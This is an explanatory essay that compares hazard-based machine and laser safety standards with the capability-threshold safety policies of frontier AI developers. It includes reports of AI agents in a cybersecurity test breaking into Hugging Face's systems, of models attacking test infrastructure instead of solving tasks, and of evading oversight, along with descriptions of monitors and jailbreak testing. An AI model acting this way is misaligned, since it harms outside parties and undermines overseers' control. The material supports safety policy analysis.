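# Energy and force limits in machine safety standards as a model for AI controls that scale with capability

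## Hazards, energy limits and capability thresholds

Safety standards for machinery, lasers and robots match the protection around a product to the harm it could do. A laser pointer needs little more than a label, while a laser that cuts steel needs an enclosure and locks. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have published similar policies, promising stronger protections as their models become able to do more dangerous things. These policies base protections on capability, meaning what a model can do when someone puts it to work, whereas the machine standards mostly use physical quantities such as energy, force and speed. How useful the standards are as a model for AI policy depends on how far capability behaves like energy.

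### Hazard, harm, risk and safeguard

A moving robot arm that lifts car doors in a factory is a hazard, which means a potential source of harm, such as a broken rib or a crushed hand. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is in a given use. An arm swinging at full speed in an empty, locked hall is still a hazard, but it carries almost no risk until a technician walks in. A safeguard is any measure that keeps the hazard from causing harm, such as a fence around the arm, an interlock that cuts the power when somebody opens the gate, or a cap on the arm's speed.

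The same machine can therefore pose different risks in different settings. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the controls would include a limit on the force of any contact. In the factory the people in danger are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may well be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

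*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) takes its technical definition of safety from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what counts as tolerable. A safe machine may therefore still hurt someone, but its remaining risk is low enough for people to accept.

### Energy as the cause of injury

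For a long time, injury researchers had not identified an agent that causes injuries the way microbes cause disease. John Gordon compared injuries with epidemics in 1949, but he treated objects such as a loose floorboard or a glass door as the agent, and many injuries involve neither. In 1961 James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell University, proposed a better candidate, energy: "Injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." He listed its forms as mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical. Three months later the public health physician William Haddon reached nearly the same view without having read Gibson, as he recounts in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980). Haddon's version also covers drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning, which interfere with the body's own energy exchange, and frostbite,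 which comes from too little heat.

Runyan and Baker, in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, summarize Haddon's point that energy causes injury only in quantities and at rates that the body cannot withstand. A rocket gives an astronaut's body an enormous amount of mechanical energy, but slowly enough that the forces stay below the level that injures a healthy adult. Researchers measured that level and found it surprisingly high. Hugh De Haven studied people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. John Stapp, properly strapped in, went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, an average deceleration of about twenty times gravity, without permanent injury, as Baker and Haddon (1974) report in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*. Results like these gave designers a figure to stay under. Designers can easily calculate the energy of a moving part, which is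 half its mass times the square of its speed, so halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy.

During the 1970s Haddon developed the idea into ten strategies for preventing damage. In the shorter grouping that Baker and Haddon use, a measure can act at the source, by producing less energy or none. It can act on the path, by holding the energy back, slowing its release or keeping people away from it. Or it can act on the person, by making the body harder to injure. Medical care is needed when these measures fail. For an industrial machine, Haddon's examples include shields over moving parts, an automatic shut-off if a worker gets caught, a quick release for a trapped hand and not hiring workers who injure easily.

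The strategies apply to other fields more easily than injury thresholds do. By 1980 Haddon had extended the strategies to hazards of every kind, including toxins, microbes and weapons, and had pointed out that they often work when nobody knows the exact cause. A guard over a gear, for example, protects a hand regardless of how the hand got there. An injury threshold depends on a measurement of how much force or heat a body can take. Where nobody has made that measurement, a designer has no figure to stay under.

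### Design the hazard out, then guard it, then warn

Machine designers work with a ranking of measures that follows much the same logic. It comes from ISO 12100, the standard that sets out general principles for designing safe machinery. The designer starts by defining the limits of the machine (what people will use it for, how much space it needs, how long it will last), then identifies the hazards over its whole life, from transport to scrapping, and estimates and evaluates the risk of each. Where a risk is too high, the designer reduces it in three steps, always in the same order:

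1. Inherently safe design: remove the hazard, or make it smaller.
2. Safeguarding: put guards and protective devices around whatever hazard remains.
3. Information for use: warn people about the rest through labels, signals and manuals.

*How to Reduce Risks*, an explainer from the industrial safety component maker IDEC, lists limits on force and speed under the first step in reducing risk. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the AI auditing project ExamAI, gives the example of a less powerful engine, which cannot drive the moving parts fast enough to cause the worst injuries.

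The order reflects how measures fail. According to an older edition of the standard (ISO, 2003), features built into a machine tend to keep working, while even a good guard can break down or be bypassed, and people may ignore the instructions. Baker and Haddon had evidence of this from cars. Professionally made television messages, shown many times to half of a town's cable viewers, did not increase seat-belt use. Buzzers and warning lights did little better, because most drivers found ways around them. A lock that stopped the car from starting until the front-seat occupants had dealt with their belts raised use from about a quarter of drivers to only about half. Haddon preferred "passive" measures, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. A smaller motor is a clear example of such a measure.

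### What standards are and how they bind

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish standards, which are technical documents that committees of experts have agreed on. Anyone can buy them. For example, ISO 10218-2, on the safety of industrial robot applications, costs 227 Swiss francs and is meant for robot makers, installers and the factories that use robots (ISO, 2025). *AI at work* (2021) describes the hierarchy of machinery standards. ISO 12100, the only "type A" standard, sets out principles for all machines. Type B standards cover a safety topic that many machines share, such as the reliability of control systems, and type C standards cover one kind of machine. For software and electronics, ISO 12100 refers designers to IEC 61508, the basic standard on functional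 safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly.

Neither body can compel anyone to follow its standards, whose force comes mostly from law. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, a manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment and apply protective measures in a set order of priority, as Pilz's *Principles for the safe design of machinery* explains, and ISO 12100 gives a method for doing so. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally recognized for this purpose, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Buyers also write standards into contracts. Some laws impose a duty directly. British regulations of 1992, for example, require operators of offshore oil and gas installations to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling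 Arguments* (2026) uses that example and the car industry's ISO 26262 to show what frontier AI still lacks.

### Frontier models, capability thresholds and AI safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. It can write software, answer questions about virology and plan a holiday, and its developer does not know in advance everything people will ask of it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organization METR, defines the capability thresholds in these policies as the points where a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes the principle as an if-then commitment: if a model has enough biological knowledge to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company should bring in stricter protections.

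AI safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, training that teaches a model to refuse, and security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies based on thresholds and safeguards, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). California now requires large frontier developers to publish such a policy.

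### Limiting the source and adding guards

The term "energy limit" covers two practices that lead to quite different machines. Engineers can cap the energy source, giving a robot arm a light frame and a low speed so that a collision stays below the level that hurts. They may then be able to remove the fence. Collaborative robots are based on this approach, and Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, contrast them with traditional industrial robots in cages. Alternatively, engineers can leave the source as large as the job demands and add guards as it grows. The arm keeps its power and speed, the fence stays, and the gate interlock has to be more dependable because its failure would do more harm.

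Functional safety standards formalize the practice of adding guards. The ExamAI paper describes how an engineer rates a function on several risk parameters, uses those ratings to determine a Safety Integrity Level, and then chooses from the combinations of measures that the level allows. Higher risk requires more measures, but the calculation does not limit the machine's power.

Frontier AI policies mostly resemble the fenced robot. In Anthropic's original scheme, a model that crosses a threshold requires stricter safeguards but keeps its capability. Capping the hazard at its source would mean leaving dangerous material out of the training data, removing the ability after training, or not building the model. Under the order set out in ISO 12100, a designer would consider those options before adding a filter.

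There are fair objections to applying this order to AI so directly. A weaker robot lifts less, but limiting an AI may sacrifice more, since the dangerous capability is often the useful one. McDermid and colleagues note that the autonomy that worries developers could equally be used to search for cancer biomarkers or draw cats. It is also hard to say which AI measures count as inherently safe design. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts the three-step hierarchy to AI by ordering mitigations from data through model and system to the wider ecosystem. Training a model to refuse ranks near the top because it changes the model itself. Yet the knowledge remains in the model, and a clever prompt or further training may bring it out, so refusal looks more like a guard. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) uses "inherently safe design" differently, to mean models that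 people can interpret and that do not rely on features with no causal bearing on the outcome.

### Who has compared AI with machine safety

Most comparisons have been with industries where one accident can kill hundreds of people. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett review risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for use by AI developers. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, look for the shared features of risk management that made nuclear energy and aviation safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the companies' policies with international risk management standards, and credits the policies with concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and triggers for testing.

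Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling microbes. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) points out that biosafety levels stop at four, while the AI levels have no upper limit, and warns that an open-ended scale may give the impression that safeguards can always keep up with capability. This is a good objection to any scheme that only adds safeguards, because the developers of a future model have no list of its hazards, whereas level-four laboratories handle microbes that are already known.

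Writers from machine and system safety tend to doubt that the model is the right thing to grade. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that technical choices about a model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe, because safety arises from the whole arrangement of people, institutions and technology. Singhal reaches a similar conclusion from the Guide 51 definition, arguing that developers test whether a model stays within boundaries they set themselves, which does not establish that society would tolerate the remaining risk. McDermid and colleagues find that frontier policies treat risk as an aspect of capability and mostly assess it without a context of use. Instead of calling a critical capability a hazard, they compare it to what aviation engineers call a "particular risk", such as an engine that bursts and cuts the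 power, hydraulic and fuel lines around it.

In a robotic laboratory, an interlock can stop a robot from hitting a technician, but it cannot stop the release of a harmful protocol, which can do damage without a robot. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore recommends separate controls for equipment safety and biosecurity. There seem to be no published comparisons of capability thresholds with laser classes or with the force limits of collaborative robots, although those standards tie safeguards to a measured quantity most directly.

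Nearly everyone in this literature accepts that a more dangerous system needs more protection, but they disagree about how to measure danger. For a robot arm, the measure could be the power of the motor, the force that reaches a person, or the chance of injury in a particular workplace, and an engineer would design the robot's work cell differently for each. AI safeguards could similarly depend on a model's capability, either by sorting models into classes or by capping what they can do. They could also depend on risk or on the application in which someone uses the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses risk as an alternative to capability thresholds. For a system that chooses its own actions, safeguards might have to depend on how much it can do without anyone's approval.

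## How frontier AI policies tie safeguards to capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is Google's AI laboratory, use different vocabularies in their policies but follow much the same procedure. For a biological weapon it runs like this:

1. Name a threat. Someone with some scientific training might use a model to make and release a dangerous virus.
2. Describe the capability that would make the threat real. Here it is the ability to give such a person significant help.
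3. Test for it. Staff and outside experts set the model questions and tasks, and judge whether it fits the description or is getting close.
4. Apply the matching safeguards, such as filters on requests about pathogens and tighter security around the model's weights.
5. Hold the model back if the safeguards are missing or too weak.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the second and third steps in detail. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, and sets the threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need for one of them. Models keep improving between full assessments, so Google also sets an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before the real one. In a process called elicitation, testers try to bring out the most a model can do by giving it extra computing time and software tools, because its eventual users will do the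 same.

At the second step, a machine standard could give a number, but the AI policies give a description of a sentence or two, and people at the company decide whether a model fits it. The three companies differ most at the fifth step, where holding back puts them at a disadvantage.

### Anthropic, from fixed levels to version 3.4

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the one most like a machine safety standard. Its AI Safety Levels attached safeguards to each level of capability. Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

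Anthropic then dismantled this structure in stages, which it lists in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Until October 2024, "ASL" could mean either a class of models or a group of safeguards. Version 2.0 kept only the second meaning, so that a model could get strict protections for one dangerous capability without moving into a higher class. It also dropped the instruction that testers spend 1% of computing power on elicitation, and the sixfold buffer of further scaling between a tested model and the danger point, which was similar to the safety factor an engineer adds to a load limit. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was too immature to say how large the buffer should be.

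In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy split the threshold for AI research and development (R&D) in two and added another for helping moderately resourced states with their weapons programs. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." In May 2025, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

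Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The company now argues that the risk to society depends on several developers at once. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The new policy therefore pairs each threshold with two sets of safeguards: those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It also found lists of specific controls for future models too rigid, so the policy now asks for a strong argument that a system is safe instead.

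The worry about competitors is reasonable for a voluntary policy. Machine makers have less reason to worry because the same law binds their rivals, and Anthropic would prefer that third parties govern all the relevant developers. Still, a former condition for building a model is now partly a plan, which a company can revise more easily than a condition.

Smaller revisions followed in April, May and July. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest version on Anthropic's policy page as of the page's December 2 update.

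### The four thresholds in version 3.4

A model reaches the first threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ASL-3 set. The filters in this set are separate models called classifiers, and trusted users can get exemptions. Red-teamers, who attack the system to test it, and outsiders seeking bug bounties look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its restrictions. The recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic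 expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it.

A higher threshold covers new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The main obstacle to making one today is expertise, which perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. A model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for one of them, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could go from design to release. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protections that even such a team would be unlikely to get past. That would probably mean security around level 4 of the research institute RAND's five levels for protecting model weights. Anthropic promises less for itself. It will apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to a wider range of requests, work out which routes to a new weapon are most worrying, and advise policymakers on spotting them early.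 It does not say that it expects to meet the industry recommendation for this threshold.

The threshold for misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, depends on use as well as ability. It applies to systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. The danger is sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by a model that helps to train its successor. An identical model with no access to anything important would fall below the threshold, much as a robot arm in a locked hall carries little risk. Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that AI systems will not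 carry out such sabotage. The argument can rest at first on what the models are unable to do, but later it would need evidence from monitoring, restricted access and code review, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive.

The most demanding threshold concerns automated R&D. Anthropic worries about any field where very fast progress could upset international security, but for now it assesses only AI research. A model could meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. The doubling counts only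 if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to produce still greater acceleration.

At this point Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for threats and suspicious behavior by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything." Other plans include systematic tests of its models' behavior, internal red-teaming that finds more jailbreaks than its bug-bounty participants do, and outside review of its reports. The industry recommendation goes much further. A developer should be able to argue that neither a team backed by a leading state nor anyone inside the company, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

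Version 3.4 has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google both have.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated R&D threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic would wait until it could too. Most real situations probably fall between these two, and for those Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

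On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined that it had met the automated R&D threshold, the most demanding one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's models had met the threshold by mid-July.

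Some of the planned safeguards were ready by then. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated red-teaming system for its biological weapons classifiers on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule. News came on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applies to release, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

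### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds for each. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open up new ones. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and models that reach Critical also need them during development.

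In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, without human intervention, it can find flaws of every level of severity that the software's makers don't yet know about in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them ("zero-day exploits"). It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

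In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices align with Californian and European law. The Preparedness Framework still defines how OpenAI manages the most serious risks, and it does not depend on the compute thresholds in those laws.

### The Astra case

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would have government agencies and AI safety organizations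 test the model. OpenAI responded before anyone had established that Astra had Critical capabilities, so serious doubt was enough to trigger its first safeguards.

The matter had become more urgent some weeks earlier, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any policy that ties safeguards to capability can fail this way, because underestimating a model's capability leaves it with too few safeguards.

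OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also required programs that run model-written code to use stronger "sandboxes", which are sealed-off computing environments, and arranged its networks so that a breach in one place would not by itself give access to the internet.

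OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

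OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because the model might have been trained on those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser, which only had to open a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

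These results are impressive, but they concern a browser and an operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge whether the results met the threshold, and it chose the more cautious answer.

The safeguards had to cover both criminals using Astra and Astra doing damage without any criminal involved. Against misuse, OpenAI relied on training the model to refuse, on classifiers, and on later detection of abuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the refusal training, which is why the other layers matter. For the second risk, OpenAI ran tests based on the Hugging Face incident, giving the models the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity test and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol,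 without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although models may increasingly be able to recognize a test, as Anthropic warns in its policy. OpenAI also added monitors that automatically stop activity they classify as unauthorized.

Astra came out on September 3, two days after the designation. Organizations in an OpenAI access program got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI initially admitted only a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders later. This restriction worked like the fence around an industrial robot, with only a few people allowed to open the gate. OpenAI acknowledged that the same checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including that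 of people trying to repair flaws before attackers find them.

OpenAI has been slower to revise the framework itself. In August it promised to develop the framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment and to fit future models better. By early December there seemed to be no new version, and OpenAI had released Astra under the old one. The closest to a revision is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 18 post that arranges the safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), highlights two of the measures: training takes place without an internet connection, and for research workloads OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

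### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024 and lists version 3.1, from April 17, 2026, as the latest. The framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, each have a recommended level of security for the model's weights. The security levels roughly follow RAND's, with an extra "2+" level for protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

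| Critical capability level | What a model at this level does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with the same scale of harm | 2+ |
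| Machine learning R&D acceleration 1 | Has already helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Machine learning R&D automation 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

"Uplift" means how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. For the first three levels, Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI.

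Google sets security levels by considering who would steal the model and how society might respond, as well as what the model can do, so the levels do not simply rise with the possible damage. It keeps models that are good at cyberattacks at level 2+, even though a state might well want to steal one, because defenders can also automate and adapt, and because stricter security slows innovation. For weapons, it reasons that the poorly resourced groups who would gain most from the model are unlikely to manage a sophisticated theft. Level 4 applies only to full automation of AI research, and Google insists that the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

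Version 3.1 also added two lower "tracked" capability levels. One covers help with weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this second level when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

When a model reaches a critical level, Google develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk, supported by a safety case. An internal governance body must find that risk acceptable before Google releases the model externally. For misuse, the framework requires these deployment safeguards only for external release, so Google can keep developing a model and use it internally without them if the weights are secure enough. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, which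 suggests the gap is real. The levels for stealth and AI research cover part of it because they also apply to high-risk internal use. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger 2+ standard but criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

### When a company cannot meet its own requirements

All three policies make allowances for competitors. Google may accept more risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, since its own release would add little risk. It may also accept weaker security if that matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's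 promises to delay depend on how far ahead or how careful its competitors are. Machinery law makes no comparable allowance for a power press manufacturer whose rivals sell presses without guards.

| Company | What triggers a step up | What the policy then requires | What happens if the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model, or the way people use it, crosses one of four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated R&D | The company's own planned safeguards, plus a public account of the risk. The stricter industry standard is a recommendation | Anthropic delays if it has a clear lead past the R&D threshold, or if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures. Otherwise it would strongly consider a pause |
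| OpenAI | A model reaches High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. With Astra, failure to rule out Critical was enough for the first steps | At High, adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development as well | OpenAI holds the model back. With Astra it paused some training and delayed parts of the release. It may adjust the requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without them |
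| Google | A model reaches a critical capability level, or a lower tracked level. An alert threshold prompts a closer look beforehand | Security for the weights, deployment safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels | No external release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk. That body may take into account what rival models can do and how well their developers protect them |

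## First view: sort AI models into hazard classes, as lasers are sorted

Some people who want stricter AI rules would like a common scale of hazard classes for models, with a public body setting the levels for every developer. Lasers already have such a scale. The international standard IEC 60825-1 divides laser products into a short list of classes, and a product's class determines most of what the maker has to build in and what the buyer has to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by contrast, each wrote their own thresholds, and each decides for itself when a model has crossed one.

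### How the laser classes work

The laser standard uses two connected limits. The maximum permissible exposure is the highest level of laser light that the eye or skin can receive without expected injury. The accessible emission limit is the highest output that a person could be exposed to from a product in a given class. STFC's *Classes of laser* (2020), an appendix to a British research council's safety code, explains that emission limits are generally given in watts or joules, measured through an opening of a set size at a set position. A maker can often work out a laser's class from its design without taking measurements.

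Class 2 is a good example of how one limit follows from the other. It covers weak visible lasers, such as many pointers and barcode scanners. People blink or turn away from a bright light, and the standard assumes that they do so within 0.25 seconds. For visible light and an exposure of about this length, the eye can safely receive 18 × t^0.75 joules per square metre, where t is the time in seconds. A quarter of a second gives 6.4 joules per square metre. Dividing by the time turns this into a power of about 25 watts per square metre. A wide-open pupil is about 7 mm across, so its area is π × (3.5 mm)², or 0.0000385 square metres. The most power that may enter the eye is therefore

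25.5 W/m² × 0.0000385 m² ≈ 0.00098 W, or about 1 milliwatt (mW),

and 1 mW is the Class 2 limit.

A Class 1 laser has to be safe even for someone who does not blink. For exposures of ten seconds or more, the limit for a small red or green beam falls to 10 watts per square metre, or about 0.4 mW through the same pupil. The limit for blue light is even lower.

| Class | Limit for continuous visible light | What the beam can do | Typical controls |
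|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0.4 mW for red and green, less for blue | Safe in normal use | None for the user |
| 1M | Class 1 limit through a 7 mm opening, but more in the whole beam | Safe for the naked eye, possibly harmful through binoculars | Label warning against optical instruments |
| 2 | 1 mW | Safe for a brief accidental look, but can dazzle | Label warning people not to stare into the beam |
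| 2M | Class 2 limit through a 7 mm opening, but more in the whole beam | As Class 2 for the naked eye, possibly harmful through binoculars | Both warnings |
| 3R | 5 mW | Unsafe to look into, with a low risk of injury | Label warning against eye exposure, basic instruction for users |
| 3B | 500 mW | High risk of eye injury from the beam or a mirror-like reflection | Key switch, interlock connector, warning light, eyewear, trained staff, restricted area |
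| 4 | None | Even light scattered off a wall can injure; may burn skin or start a fire | As Class 3B, with an enclosure where possible and protection against fire and burns |

The key switch keeps unauthorized people from starting the laser. The interlock connector lets the owner wire the laser to the room's door so the beam stops when somebody walks in. People who have to work near an open beam need eyewear that blocks that laser's wavelength.

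Schulmeister (2017), in *The new edition of the international laser product safety standard IEC 60825-1*, explains that the emission limits up to Class 3R are based directly on the exposure limits for the eye. For visible light, Class 3R allows five times the output of Class 2. Looking directly into the beam can therefore exceed the exposure limit, but that limit includes a safety margin, so the chance of injury is small. STFC adds that exceeding the limit would still break British workplace rules.

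The border between Class 3B and Class 4 roughly separates beams whose scattered light is normally safe from those whose scattered light is not, and it does not come directly from the exposure limits. Under STFC's conditions, a person may look at the spot that a Class 3B beam makes on a matt surface for up to ten seconds from at least 130 mm away. Class 4 covers everything above 500 mW, so a one-watt laser that can burn skin is in the same class as a ten-kilowatt machine that cuts steel.

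The two M classes exist because the hazard can depend on whether the user looks into the beam through an instrument such as binoculars. A wide beam may carry much more power than can enter the pupil. Binoculars with 50 mm lenses gather light from an area (50/7)² ≈ 51 times that of a 7 mm pupil and can direct it into the eye. Schulmeister notes that since 2014 makers have been able to skip the telescope test for products intended only for indoor use, if nobody there is reasonably likely to look into the beam with binoculars. The classification therefore depends on some assumptions about how people behave, even though its limits are precise.

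### A Class 4 laser inside a Class 1 product

A product can be in Class 1 either because its laser is too weak to hurt anyone or because nobody can reach the beam. STFC mentions laser printers, photocopiers and DVD players as everyday products with enclosed lasers. An industrial cutter with a laser of several kilowatts can still qualify if its cabinet contains the light and an interlock shuts off the beam when someone opens the door.

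The laser inside is still a Class 4 laser. A service engineer who overrides the interlock to adjust the mirrors is working with an open Class 4 beam and needs the eyewear, training and restricted area that go with it. STFC's code covers enclosed lasers despite their Class 1 label because the housing needs some maintenance and servicing may expose the beam. If the cutter's owner makes a permanent hole in the cabinet, the old label no longer applies. Anyone who significantly modifies a laser takes on the manufacturer's duties, including classifying it again.

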